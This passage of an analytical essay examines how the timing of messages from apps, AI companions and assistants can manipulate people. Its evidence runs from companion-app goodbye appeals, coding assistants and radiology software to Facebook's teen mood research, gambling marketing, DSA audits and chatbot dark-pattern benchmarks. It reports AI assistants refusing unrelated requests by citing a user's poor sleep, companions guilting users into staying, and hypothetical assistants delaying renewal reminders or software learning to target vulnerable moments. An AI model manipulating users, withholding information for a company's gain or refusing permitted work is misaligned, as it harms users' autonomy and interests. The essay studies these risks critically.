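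| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, appears to refer to messages. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Some of the extra messages were a direct result of the hint, since people had to write back to learn what the "one more thing" was. Many of those who kept writing still wanted to go. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people answered one of the appeals, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving.

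All six replies came straight after the goodbye, so the experiment shows that wording matters at a sensitive moment but doesn't measure the effect of timing. A follow-up with 1,160 people came slightly closer to measuring it by varying the length of the chat before the goodbye. The hint worked about equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. But it still always followed a goodbye, so the follow-up tested how well people needed to know Jessie for the hint to work, not whether the goodbye was an unusually good moment to influence them.

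Researchers could test the effect of timing by letting people leave whenever they liked, having the AI send "I want to say one more thing" either mid-chat or after the person says goodbye, and comparing the total length of the chats. The timing might matter a lot, because the message can only delay someone's departure if they are already leaving.

The hint kept people longest and made them no more eager to quit the app than a neutral reply did, so a company that relied on complaints might never learn about it. A reviewer who read the hint on its own would also find nothing wrong with it, so tests that score chatbot text for manipulation would need to include the user's goodbye that came before it.

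### When someone is in the middle of work

A companion that answers a goodbye is replying to the user, but by October 2026 several companies also offered assistants that start conversations. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), a column by an investor and blogger, discusses Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Copilot, GrokBot and a start-up called Instinct, with Anthropic's Duet on the way. Chiang Rai Times' *OpenAI's Introduces ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) used the phrase "The AI That Wakes Up Before You Do" for ChatGPT Pulse, OpenAI's move in this direction a year earlier.

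With the user's permission, the newer assistants monitor email, calendars and to-do lists and decide what to bring up. One reminded Siegler to answer a message by the deadline stated in it. A deadline limits when a reminder is useful, but it can still leave hours or days to choose from. Siegler doesn't explain how the assistants choose a time within that period. The column quotes Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, as saying that it works "in the way I believe we all want AI to act", but the quote doesn't explain how Instinct decides when to speak.

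According to Siegler, companies want their assistants to speak first because many people try an assistant once and then can't think what else to ask. Instinct therefore messaged users from the start to tell them what it could do, and Siegler thinks such prompts are the key to keeping people using these services. But too many messages would annoy people into switching the assistant off, so its maker faces much the same trade-off as Douyin.

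Programming tools offer better evidence on timing, because they record exactly what a person was doing when a suggestion appeared. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added an assistant to a code editor made by JetBrains and studied 15 professional developers over five working days. It offered help with code quality in three situations:

- **After a commit**, when the developer had just saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. Developers opened 52% of 155 offers.
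- **After an unclear request** to the editor's AI. They opened 46% of 35 offers and dismissed 23%.
- **After rejecting an edit** proposed by the AI. They opened 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers welcome suggestions at natural breaks and find them disruptive in mid-task. Their figures only partly support this. Developers who make an unclear request are also in mid-task, yet they opened offers made at that point nearly as often as offers made after a commit. The difference was six points in favour of commits, but even if every offer counts as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 12 points in favour of unclear requests to 24 points in favour of commits.

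The offers after a rejected edit clearly did worse, but those developers had just turned down help from an AI. They may have been tired of the AI rather than busy, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement". The offers also differed in content and placement. After a commit, the assistant used a corner pop-up to propose reviewing the finished work, while in the other two cases it put a small cue next to the cursor.

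A cleaner test would be easy to run with the same tool. After each commit, the assistant could randomly offer its review either immediately or ten minutes later, when the developer was probably busy with something else. The review would be the same, so any difference in how often developers opened it would be due to the timing.

The paper also reports that developers took 45 seconds to respond to suggested code in chats the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. The abstract attributes the difference to good timing, but the two groups of chats also differ in whether developers had asked for help. People probably ask for help with harder problems, which take longer to think about.

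Recognising a break is difficult too. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of another programming assistant, users engaged with 53% of 398 unprompted contributions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Speaking up between tasks worked best overall. But when the assistant treated every completed block of code as the end of a task, it spoke too often, and users ignored about half of its signals. It also mistook selecting code or writing a comment for a sign that the user wanted help.

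The writers studied in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged a suggestion's timing by whether it fitted what they were trying to do at that moment. The same visible event, such as a pause, could come from a writer who was stuck or one who was thinking happily. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When Should an AI Act?*, as part of a general model of when assistants should act or wait, though they haven't tested the model.

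### Why a short delay can look so effective

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) studied a tool that suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. At first, the tool made a suggestion after every keystroke. Later, it waited for a pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally it adjusted the wait according to how many suggestions the developer had recently accepted.

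| Rule | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% |
| Adjusted delay | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% |

The acceptance rate nearly quadrupled, but much of this may come from showing fewer suggestions. If a tool shows five suggestions while a developer writes a line of code, and the developer accepts only the last one, the acceptance rate is 20%. If the tool waits and shows only that last suggestion, the rate is 100%, even though the developer has accepted the same code.

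Al Awad and colleagues emphasise that the delay almost eliminated "blind" rejections, which people make within 0.3 seconds, presumably without reading. But these rejections explain very little of the improvement. There were only 453 of them in the period without a delay, and leaving them all out would raise the acceptance rate from 4.9% to 5.3%.

The test also had only nine regular users, who went through the three periods in the same order, so the differences between periods may be due to users learning the tool. A suggestion made after a pause is also based on more of the developer's code than one made after the first letter. Waiting changed the number and timing of suggestions, and probably their content too.

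### When an expert makes a judgement

Opening a suggestion does not commit a person to following it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether timing can change what experts conclude. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Software estimated how likely each finding was and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

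| Measure | Output shown at the start | Output shown after provisional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the software was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

The overall rates of agreement and accuracy are less informative than they look, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have been right on 93% of them, more often than either group, and would have agreed with the software on 89%.

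The flagged findings are a better measure of the software's influence. Radiologists who saw the flags at the start reported six percentage points more of these findings, though with so few participants the difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

Fogliato and colleagues found stronger evidence by looking at findings close to the 60% cutoff. Radiologists who saw the software's output at the start reported 20% of the findings it scored just below the cutoff and 48% of those it scored just above. The scores on either side were almost the same, so the red triangle probably accounts for most of the 28-point jump. Among radiologists who had already recorded an answer, the jump was only 15 points, from 25% to 40%. A fuller analysis confirmed that the triangle had more influence when radiologists saw it early (p < 0.01).

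Timing mattered less when the stakes were higher. For findings that needed immediate care, radiologists reported 67% of flagged cases if they saw the flags early and 65% if they saw them late.

The late output had little influence because people changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the software. But the groups differed in more than timing, since only one had to record an answer before seeing the output. People may stick to an answer because they have committed to it or because changing it takes effort. Delaying the output by two minutes, without asking for a provisional answer, would show how much the delay alone matters.

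Whether early advice improves accuracy depends on how good the advice is. For the clearer findings, seeing the output at the start raised accuracy by 2 points when the software was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of findings the software gets right, then:

change in accuracy from early advice = 2 × p − 4 × (1 − p)

This is positive if p is above two-thirds. The software was correct on 94% of all findings, which helps explain why the group that relied on it more did slightly better overall. The margins of error are wide, so the true break-even point could be quite different from two-thirds.

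*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a newer experiment in which physicians who got the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis were more accurate than those who got it along with the case. Physicians who got no advice were the least accurate. The physicians who diagnosed before getting advice examined the case more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

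The veterinary software gave percentages and flags without reasons, which may be why the radiologists seldom changed their minds. The physicians had to think aloud in their experiment, which may have made them more careful than usual. Together, the two experiments suggest that people are more likely to follow AI advice they see early, but that late advice can improve decisions if people are willing to reconsider.

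*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a much larger trial, shows that AI advice can affect real medical decisions. It covers more than 10,000 visits to a public hospital in China, where researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before they saw the doctor. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, yet clinical decisions shifted in the direction of its advice. This is a sending effect rather than a timing effect, because no group got the same advice at a different point in the visit.

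With a chatbot, changing who speaks first can also change the advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns an AI that can read a clinician's reasoning before giving its own. As the title indicates, that reasoning can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem because their software analyzed only the X-ray. A similar experiment with a chatbot would have to set the advice before the person said anything.

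### Writing a message to fit the moment

In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) designed an assistant for urgent tasks, such as merging onto a highway, that jointly decides what to say and when to say it. At each step, it either stays silent or picks a topic, a length and how early in the sentence to put the key instruction. Speech takes about 0.3 seconds a word, so a ten-word warning takes about three seconds, which may be too long if another car is already close. The assistant can just say "Slow down!" instead, but a driver who doesn't know why may brake too hard. In tests with simulated people, this approach raised success rates by more than 40% over methods that ignored such delays.

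An assistant that chooses when to speak may leave researchers with no timing effect to measure, because some messages fit only one moment. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" makes no sense in the middle of a chat, so researchers can't compare its effect there with its effect at the end. They could compare an assistant that chooses its moments with one that has to speak at random times, but the difference would reflect both the timing and the benefit of writing something to suit the moment.

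Assistants can also know much more about a person's state than Ally+, which had to guess from clues such as whether the phone was locked. People may tell an assistant that they slept badly or had an argument. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collected public reports of assistants using what they knew. According to one user, an assistant brought up an earlier remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. Another assistant reportedly declined to write one more image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day.

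Yang selected these accounts from thousands of search results, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. In both cases, the behaviour may even have been meant to help. But a shopping assistant could use a record of a user's bad night's sleep to choose when to make an offer.

### Influence by saying nothing

In the two cases above from Yang's collection, the assistant refused openly. An assistant can also not mention something, which matters more than silence from a social network because people rely on the assistant to speak up. Someone whose assistant watches their inbox may stop checking for renewal notices themselves.

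Suppose 40 of every 100 users would cancel a subscription if the assistant reminded them before it renewed, and only 10 would cancel without a reminder. Sending the reminder would cause 30 more cancellations, so withholding it keeps those 30 people paying. A reminder on the day after the renewal would have nearly the same result as silence, but anyone who later read the conversation would find a truthful and apparently helpful message.

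Some experimental evidence suggests that delay alone can make decisions worse. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams worked on a new product with help from a chatbot, which shared information critical to their decision in either the first or the second half of the task. Teams that got the information in the first half made better decisions. Both groups eventually got it, so the chatbot affected their decisions without saying anything false or permanently withholding anything.

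Programming tools already withhold suggestions simply because the developer is unlikely to accept them. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses typing speed, pauses, recent acceptances and similar signs, but not the code itself, to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion. The filter blocked 768 of 2,190 suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

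The filter can't have caused all of that increase just by removing unwanted suggestions. At the old rate, developers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190. Even if the filter had blocked none of those, the acceptance rate among the remaining 1,422 would have been 28%. The rest of the increase may have come from developers paying more attention because the tool interrupted them less, or from changes in their work between the two periods, which the researchers didn't randomize.

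The filter's decisions are easy to record because each one is about whether to request a single suggestion. LinkedIn's engineers likewise know which notification their system held back when it waits. A consumer assistant's silence is much harder to record usefully, because an assistant that has read someone's whole inbox could mention thousands of things at any moment. An auditor who saw in the log that it said nothing at 9 am couldn't tell whether it had noticed the renewal notice and decided not to mention it.

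## Messages timed to moments of weakness

Critics have accused companies of saving their messages for times when people feel insecure, are losing control of their gambling or have just received money for food. These accusations often merge three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Detection:** the company could tell when people were in that state.
- **Timing:** it sent messages at those moments because of the state.
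- **Effect:** people acted differently because of the timing.

In the four cases below, nobody has published a measurement of the effect, and only the soda case includes outside data on timing.

| Case | Detection | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2017 research on teenagers | Press reports of a leaked document | Facebook denies it | No measurement |
| Ads after deleted selfies | A former executive alleges it | A former executive alleges it | No measurement |
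| Sky Betting's marketing to a problem gambler | The company profiled him, but the appeal didn't turn on what it knew of his addiction | Not an issue in the appeal | He alleges it, but the appeal didn't decide it |
| Soda marketing around food-benefit days | Unnecessary, because payment dates are public | More displays around payment days, for disputed reasons | No measurement |

### Facebook's research on teenagers' moods

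In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about young users. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the 23-page document described monitoring posts and pictures in real time to work out when people as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". It also mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Facebook's sales staff were apparently using the research in a pitch to one of Australia's four biggest banks, according to The Conversation's *Protecting young people’s privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties*.

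Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it did not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state. It said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, that nobody had used the research to target ads, and that the researcher had not followed the company's review process. Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reported that Australia's online safety regulator for children spoke with Facebook and then said it understood the data to be anonymous and aggregated. The regulator's statement seems to rest on Facebook's own account.

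The reports are reasonable evidence that Facebook could detect teenagers' moods, at least in aggregate, and thought advertisers would be interested. They don't show that Facebook timed any ad to a mood.

Business Insider quotes a finding that young people spend Monday to Thursday building confidence and the weekend broadcasting their achievements. An advertiser who knew this could book ads for Mondays without any tool for targeting emotions.

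Suppose teenagers respond like the customers in the earlier shopping example, buying after 10% of ads when they feel insecure and 2% otherwise. Suppose they also feel insecure 30% of the time from Monday to Thursday and 10% of the time from Friday to Sunday. Ads then lead to a purchase 4.4% of the time on the earlier days and 2.8% on the later ones, or about 3.7% over the week. Booking only the earlier days gives a timing leverage of 4.4 / 3.7, or about 1.2. An advertiser who could pick out each teenager's insecure moments could reach 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. Aggregated data can help a little, but most of the possible gain requires knowing how a particular person feels.

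### The allegation about deleted selfies

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, alleged in sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said Facebook sold access to this information and told advertisers that this was a good time to reach them. She also said that when a girl deleted a selfie, Facebook treated the deletion as a signal and shared it with advertisers, who might then try to sell her a beauty product.

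If this is accurate, it is a clear case of a timing policy aimed at a vulnerable state. Her public evidence for it is less specific. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she cited a 2016 piece of Facebook marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring traits such as emotional stability. Knowing a stable trait could help an advertiser decide whom to approach, but it is of little help in deciding when to approach them.

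Internal messages from the time cast more doubt on Facebook's denial. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company, now called Meta, and quoted an exchange about how to answer the story in *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feelings. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another conversation, an employee acknowledged "some level" of behavioural targeting.

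Sherman's reply fits poorly with the confident public statement, which Grassley called apparently misleading. But it is not an admission that Facebook targeted insecure teenagers, because a company may be unable to confirm something only because it hasn't checked. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal also described a document showing that Facebook's advertising division was developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers, though this would not establish whether advertisers ever used them.

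Meta responded to the allegations by citing its 2017 statement, and it dismissed Wynn-Williams's memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations. In September 2025, senators wrote that Meta had not fully answered the letter but had not questioned the accuracy of the messages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children*. Grassley was still asking for a full response in July 2026, according to the committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

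Neither the hearing nor Grassley's letter includes a record of an ad that followed a deleted selfie. Wynn-Williams testified that people are more likely to buy when they feel bad about themselves, but gave no sales figures. Few people would want Meta to run the experiment needed to measure the effect, which would show some girls the ad soon after they deleted a selfie and others the same ad at a random time.

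### A gambler's case against Sky Betting

A betting company can see every bet and loss, so it doesn't need to infer much from selfies. A problem gambler known in court as RTM sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its treatment of him between 2017 and 2019. His claim covered its marketing emails and how it selected him for them, according to 11KBW's *Significant Judgment on Consent in Data Protection/Privacy* (2025). He argued that this profiling and marketing had fuelled his harmful gambling, and the High Court ruled in January 2025 that he had not validly consented to them, as Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025) explains.

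The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026. Under its judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a company must show that the customer did something that clearly signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and it is irrelevant whether that particular customer was too vulnerable to make a fully autonomous choice. The court also rejected the argument, made by both Sky Betting and the data protection regulator, that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem should count when judging consent. It sent the case back to the High Court.

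Sky Betting profiled RTM and sent him targeted marketing, but the appeal concerned whether he had agreed to this, not when the messages arrived. The judges also held that the High Court had not been entitled to find that the company used cookies to personalise this marketing. Geldards' *Unlawful data processing* (2025) notes that the regulator had earlier reprimanded Sky Betting for unlawfully sharing customers' data with third parties, but that reprimand was not about timing either.

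To show that the company had timed its offers to his moments of weakness, RTM would need evidence that they came more often after heavy losses, for example, than at other times. It would be even harder to prove that the emails made him bet more. Even if he bet more after each email, the company might send more emails to customers who are already betting heavily.

### Soda displays on food-benefit days

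Ordinary shops can time their marketing without collecting any personal data. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, gives low-income Americans a monthly sum for groceries, and recipients spend most of it within a week. New York pays it during the first nine days of the month.

*Increases in Sugary Drink Marketing During Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Benefit Issuance* (Moran, Musicus and colleagues, 2018) used a 2011 survey of 630 stores in Albany, Buffalo and Syracuse. The odds that a store had a display of sugary drinks were 1.88 times as high on the days when SNAP benefits were issued as on other days. In neighbourhoods where many people received SNAP, the odds were 4.35 times as high, and elsewhere there was no difference. Displays of diet drinks and water did not change.

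Dewey (2018), in the newspaper article *Soda ad blitzes match food stamp schedules, study finds*, exaggerated the result by treating odds as probabilities and writing that shoppers were two to four times as likely to see the displays. If half of stores had a display on other days, an odds ratio of 1.88 would raise that to 65%, or 1.3 times as likely.

Surveyors visited each store once, so the study compares different stores rather than the same store at different times. Displays were much more common in the payment period than in the middle of the month, but not detectably more common than at the end. At the end of the month, stores may already have been preparing for the next payments.

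Moran and colleagues argue that ordinary paydays can't explain the result, because paydays would affect all neighbourhoods. But other benefits also arrive early in the month and would matter most in poor areas. The analysis adjusted for poorer areas having more or less marketing overall, but this adjustment doesn't rule out a different monthly pattern there.

A later study, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program issuance timing is associated with sugar-sweetened beverage marketing* (Dai, Kenney and colleagues, 2024), had a better comparison. It examined 5,152 weekly supermarket leaflets from six states. Florida spreads its benefit payments over 28 days, so its shops have little reason to time their ads to them. Compared with changes in Florida over the same days, the other states' leaflets had 2.9% more ads for sugary drinks during payment periods, or about one extra ad in every three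 or four leaflets.

The much smaller figure may mean that the New York study mostly picked up a general start-of-month pattern. Or the figure may be smaller because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a store manager can put up a display at short notice, while chains often plan leaflets far in advance.

Coca-Cola and Dr Pepper Snapple told Dewey that they didn't consider SNAP when planning their marketing, and a retail trade group denied that stores singled out recipients. Drinks companies often pay for store displays, so the data can't show who chose the timing. Stores don't seem to raise prices on payment days, though. *Issuance and Incidence* (Goldin, Homonoff and Meckel, 2022) found large monthly swings in food spending but no matching changes in store prices.

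Neither study of drinks marketing measured purchases, so the effect of the timing is unknown. It is also debatable whether people who have just been paid are vulnerable. A family with a full month's food money isn't necessarily less able to judge what to buy. A shop that displays popular goods when most customers come in may only be responding to demand.

Moran and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, spreading payments over more of the month so that shops would have no common payday to target. By July 2026, 23 states had instead approved bans on buying sugary drinks with SNAP money, according to *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (2026). In the first ten states, the bans cut the average SNAP household's purchases of the excluded drinks by 12.4%.

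### What makes timing manipulative

Sellers have long exploited weaknesses that most people share, for example by charging $9.99 instead of $10. In an influential paper, *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the American law professor Ryan Calo argued that companies dealing with customers through screens can go further, because they can study each person, find out when that person fails to act in their own interest, and adapt the sales pitch accordingly. In his view, the wrong is deliberately using what the company knows about someone to that person's disadvantage, in a way they are unlikely to notice.

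An ad triggered by a deleted selfie would fit this description closely. The soda displays fit it badly, since everyone sees them and they don't depend on information about any particular shopper. A health app that prompts someone during a craving may also hide why the prompt came at that moment, but it isn't meant to work against them.

Cass Sunstein, another law professor, is more doubtful about regulating manipulation as such. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he describes it as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and argues that it comes in too many degrees for a society with free markets and free speech to police easily. The same difficulty applies to timing. A restaurant that advertises at dinner time relies on hunger, and it is hard to say how hungry or tired a customer must be before an offer becomes unfair.

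Sunstein accepts that the case for legal action grows stronger as the sender's motives become more selfish and the message succeeds more in bypassing deliberation, so the missing measurements matter to his argument. Calo's objection applies to a company that deliberately targets insecure teenagers even if the ads sell no better. Someone who agrees with Sunstein might also condemn the company, but would have a weaker case for a new law without evidence that the timing works.

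Under either view, detecting a vulnerable state is not objectionable in itself. A helpline and a betting company could do it with the same software, so the difference between them must lie in the sender's aim and what the person agreed to.

Someone who installs an app to stop gambling may want it to watch for strong urges and step in, but a customer who ticked a box for betting offers has probably not thought about when the offers will arrive. One test is whether the customer would still agree if the company stated its rule openly. Most people would presumably refuse a rule such as "We will send you a bonus whenever you lose more than usual".

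Some would still accept, especially during a losing streak, and a company that can time its offers can also time its request for consent. The approach in RTM's case would give little protection against such timing, because it disregards the individual customer's vulnerability. Consent therefore distinguishes help from exploitation only if people give it when calm and know what kind of timing they are agreeing to.

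### When software learns the aim

The sender's aim is just as hard to rely on when software learns by itself when to send messages. Suppose a betting company trains its software to increase deposits, and the software learns to send offers after heavy losses because they work best then. As with Douyin's system, no employee needs to have intended this. Calo's account requires a company to act deliberately, so the managers could reply that they had only asked for more deposits.

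Software can learn to target moments of weakness even when the organization using it means well. Imagine a charity whose app, with users' consent, sends messages encouraging gamblers to set a spending limit. The software is rewarded whenever someone opens a message. During strong urges, people open 30 of every 100 messages and one person sets a limit. At calm moments, they open 15 and four people set a limit. The software will learn to send messages during strong urges, which doubles the number opened but cuts the number of limits by three-quarters.

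It is therefore more useful to ask what the software is rewarded for and what happens to the people it reaches in a vulnerable state. If the betting company's managers keep the software running after learning that the extra deposits come mostly from people chasing losses, they can no longer say the targeting is unintended.

Something similar could have happened at Facebook, though this is speculation. Software that learns when people are likely to buy might show beauty ads after deleted selfies, even if Facebook offered advertisers no tool for targeting emotions. Facebook's public denial would then be literally true, and Sherman would still have been right that the company couldn't rule out such targeting. Wynn-Williams goes further, alleging that Facebook told advertisers about teenagers' moods.

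Judging companies by what they know also gives them a reason not to find out. A betting company that never compares its offers with its customers' losses can honestly say it has no evidence of exploiting them. This standard would work only if companies also had a duty to check.

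## What current audits examine and what they leave out

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their design at least once a year, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. They must also pay an independent firm to audit their compliance with the Act. The risk assessment could cover harm caused by the timing of notifications, and the European Commission has included push notifications in its case against TikTok's design, according to RTÉ's *European Commission accuses TikTok of creating 'addictive design'*. But auditors have mostly checked documents, settings and samples of content.

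### What platform auditors check

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analyses how four of the first audit reports, covering YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, tested the rules on recommender systems, ads aimed at minors and ads that use sensitive data. The audit firms used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers, and inspecting code or settings at a particular moment. Those methods suit accounting controls, which usually work the same way from day to day. But a timing policy shows up only in a pattern across many moments, so an auditor could inspect every setting in an app without learning anything about the policy.

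The audit firm EY tested whether users could control their YouTube recommendations by comparing them before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG tried to find out whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period, but said it couldn't get enough evidence. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube got positive ones based on claims with little published support. A platform could therefore get a worse result because its auditor applied a more demanding test.

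EY's second audit of Google shows how narrow a finding about a recommender can be. EY checked 352 obligations across five services, including YouTube and Google Search. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists only one recommendation on recommender transparency, that Google Maps should name "recency" as a factor in its community feed instead of describing that factor in general terms. Following it would improve the description of the feed without testing how the feed treats anyone.

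EY also told Google to explain its risk scores more fully, so that auditors could repeat the scoring. Repeating a company's scoring can show that it followed its own method, but not that the method measures the risk. For each obligation, EY treated an error rate above 5% as material, though it could also count other serious problems. That threshold makes sense for routine paperwork, but a timing policy could do most of its harm through fewer than 5% of its notifications.

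BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions because the Commission was investigating them. These include the rules most relevant to timing, which cover manipulative design, risk assessment and risk mitigation. BDO did test the rules on recommender systems, and X passed them, either outright or with comments. X's overall result was negative, but BDO said this was only because of the ten provisions without a conclusion.

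Auditors can reach a view on a matter that is still under investigation. X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on some of the same matters while the Commission was investigating them, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

The companies' own risk assessments have similar gaps. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that Snap's seven pages on physical and mental well-being dealt mostly with risks from content. TikTok described a tool for limiting screen time, but neither the company's assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool worked. The institute's follow-up, *Measuring Risk II* (2026), found that YouTube and Snap still weren't turning what they can measure internally into findings that regulators or the public could use. Companies that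 test notification systems on millions of people could measure whether the timing harms some of them, but these assessments suggest that the law hasn't yet led the companies to publish such results.

### Whether researchers can request a delivery log

Article 40 of the Act lets qualifying researchers study data that is already public on a platform. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks. Notification delivery times are not public, so researchers who wanted a log of them would have to be vetted and request it.

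The Act doesn't mention delivery logs by name, and there seems to be no public decision on whether a platform must provide them. The case for access is fairly strong, because a log could show whether a platform's design harms people's well-being. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Lack of data could be an obstacle, since Twitter's records in 2022 left out decisions not to send a notification.

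Researchers have had difficulty getting access even to public data. In 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

### Tests with artificial accounts

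Researchers can also test a platform without its help by setting up accounts and recording what those accounts receive. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom monitored Snapchat's notifications for six weeks. For the first three weeks, the researcher followed no accounts, and didn't open the app at all in the first week, opened it once a day in the second, and four times a day in the third. The researcher then repeated this pattern for three more weeks while following ten accounts.

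Bits of Freedom's *New research reveals how Snapchat uses notifications to manipulate users* (2026) reports that Snapchat sent the most notifications when the researcher neither opened the app nor followed anyone. That would fit an attempt by Snapchat to bring absent users back, much as LinkedIn's rule favoured members who had stayed away. But each condition lasted only a week and this one came first, so something else about that week may explain the difference.

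Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use automated accounts on a larger scale. In their example, accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 watch videos on the same topics for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditors compare the ads each group gets. They acknowledge that current tests of this kind are oversimplified and that the simulated behaviour doesn't match that of real users.

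A platform responds to behaviour, so it is less of a problem than it seems that an artificial account never feels lonely or loses sleep. An account that scrolls until 3 am after a week of early nights might trigger the same notifications as a person who can't sleep.

The harder problem with artificial accounts is knowing which behaviour to imitate. Ten yes-or-no signals can occur in 1,024 combinations, and some signals, such as years of viewing history or a sudden drop in messages from friends, would be hard to fake. If otherwise similar accounts that behave differently get notifications at different times, that is good evidence that the timing responds to behaviour. If the times don't differ, the testers may have missed the right combination. Artificial accounts also can't show whether the timing influences anyone, because no real person receives the notifications.

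### How researchers test AI systems for manipulation

Tests of AI models mostly score text. *DarkBench* (2025) is a set of prompts that test chatbots for "dark patterns", manipulative habits such as flattering the user or favouring a particular brand. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it can't show whether the same reply would have more influence at another time.

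Poonsiriwong and colleagues used five of the benchmark's categories to build a program that monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulation. After each exchange, a language model checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it detects a dark pattern, an animated dog barks and the program asks the user to think again. Because the check includes the user's message, it could in principle catch a companion app's emotional appeal after the user says goodbye. But it wouldn't detect that an assistant had started the conversation because the user was having a bad night.

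In one experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to use dark patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. People without any protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who had only read a briefing beforehand followed 60%, and those who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Few participants noticed the manipulation, and 80% didn't flag a single manipulative reply.

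The manipulation always came at the same points in the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked better at other points. The experiment did vary when people got help, but the evidence that this timing mattered is weak. The dismissible warnings did about 6 percentage points better than the briefing, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 points in favour of the briefing to 17 in favour of the warnings.

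The warnings also differed from the briefing in content and number. On average, the dog barked a warning about 13 times during the 28 replies, including about four times when the script contained no manipulation. So many warnings may have made people more cautious in general. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers could have given another group the same number of warnings at random points.

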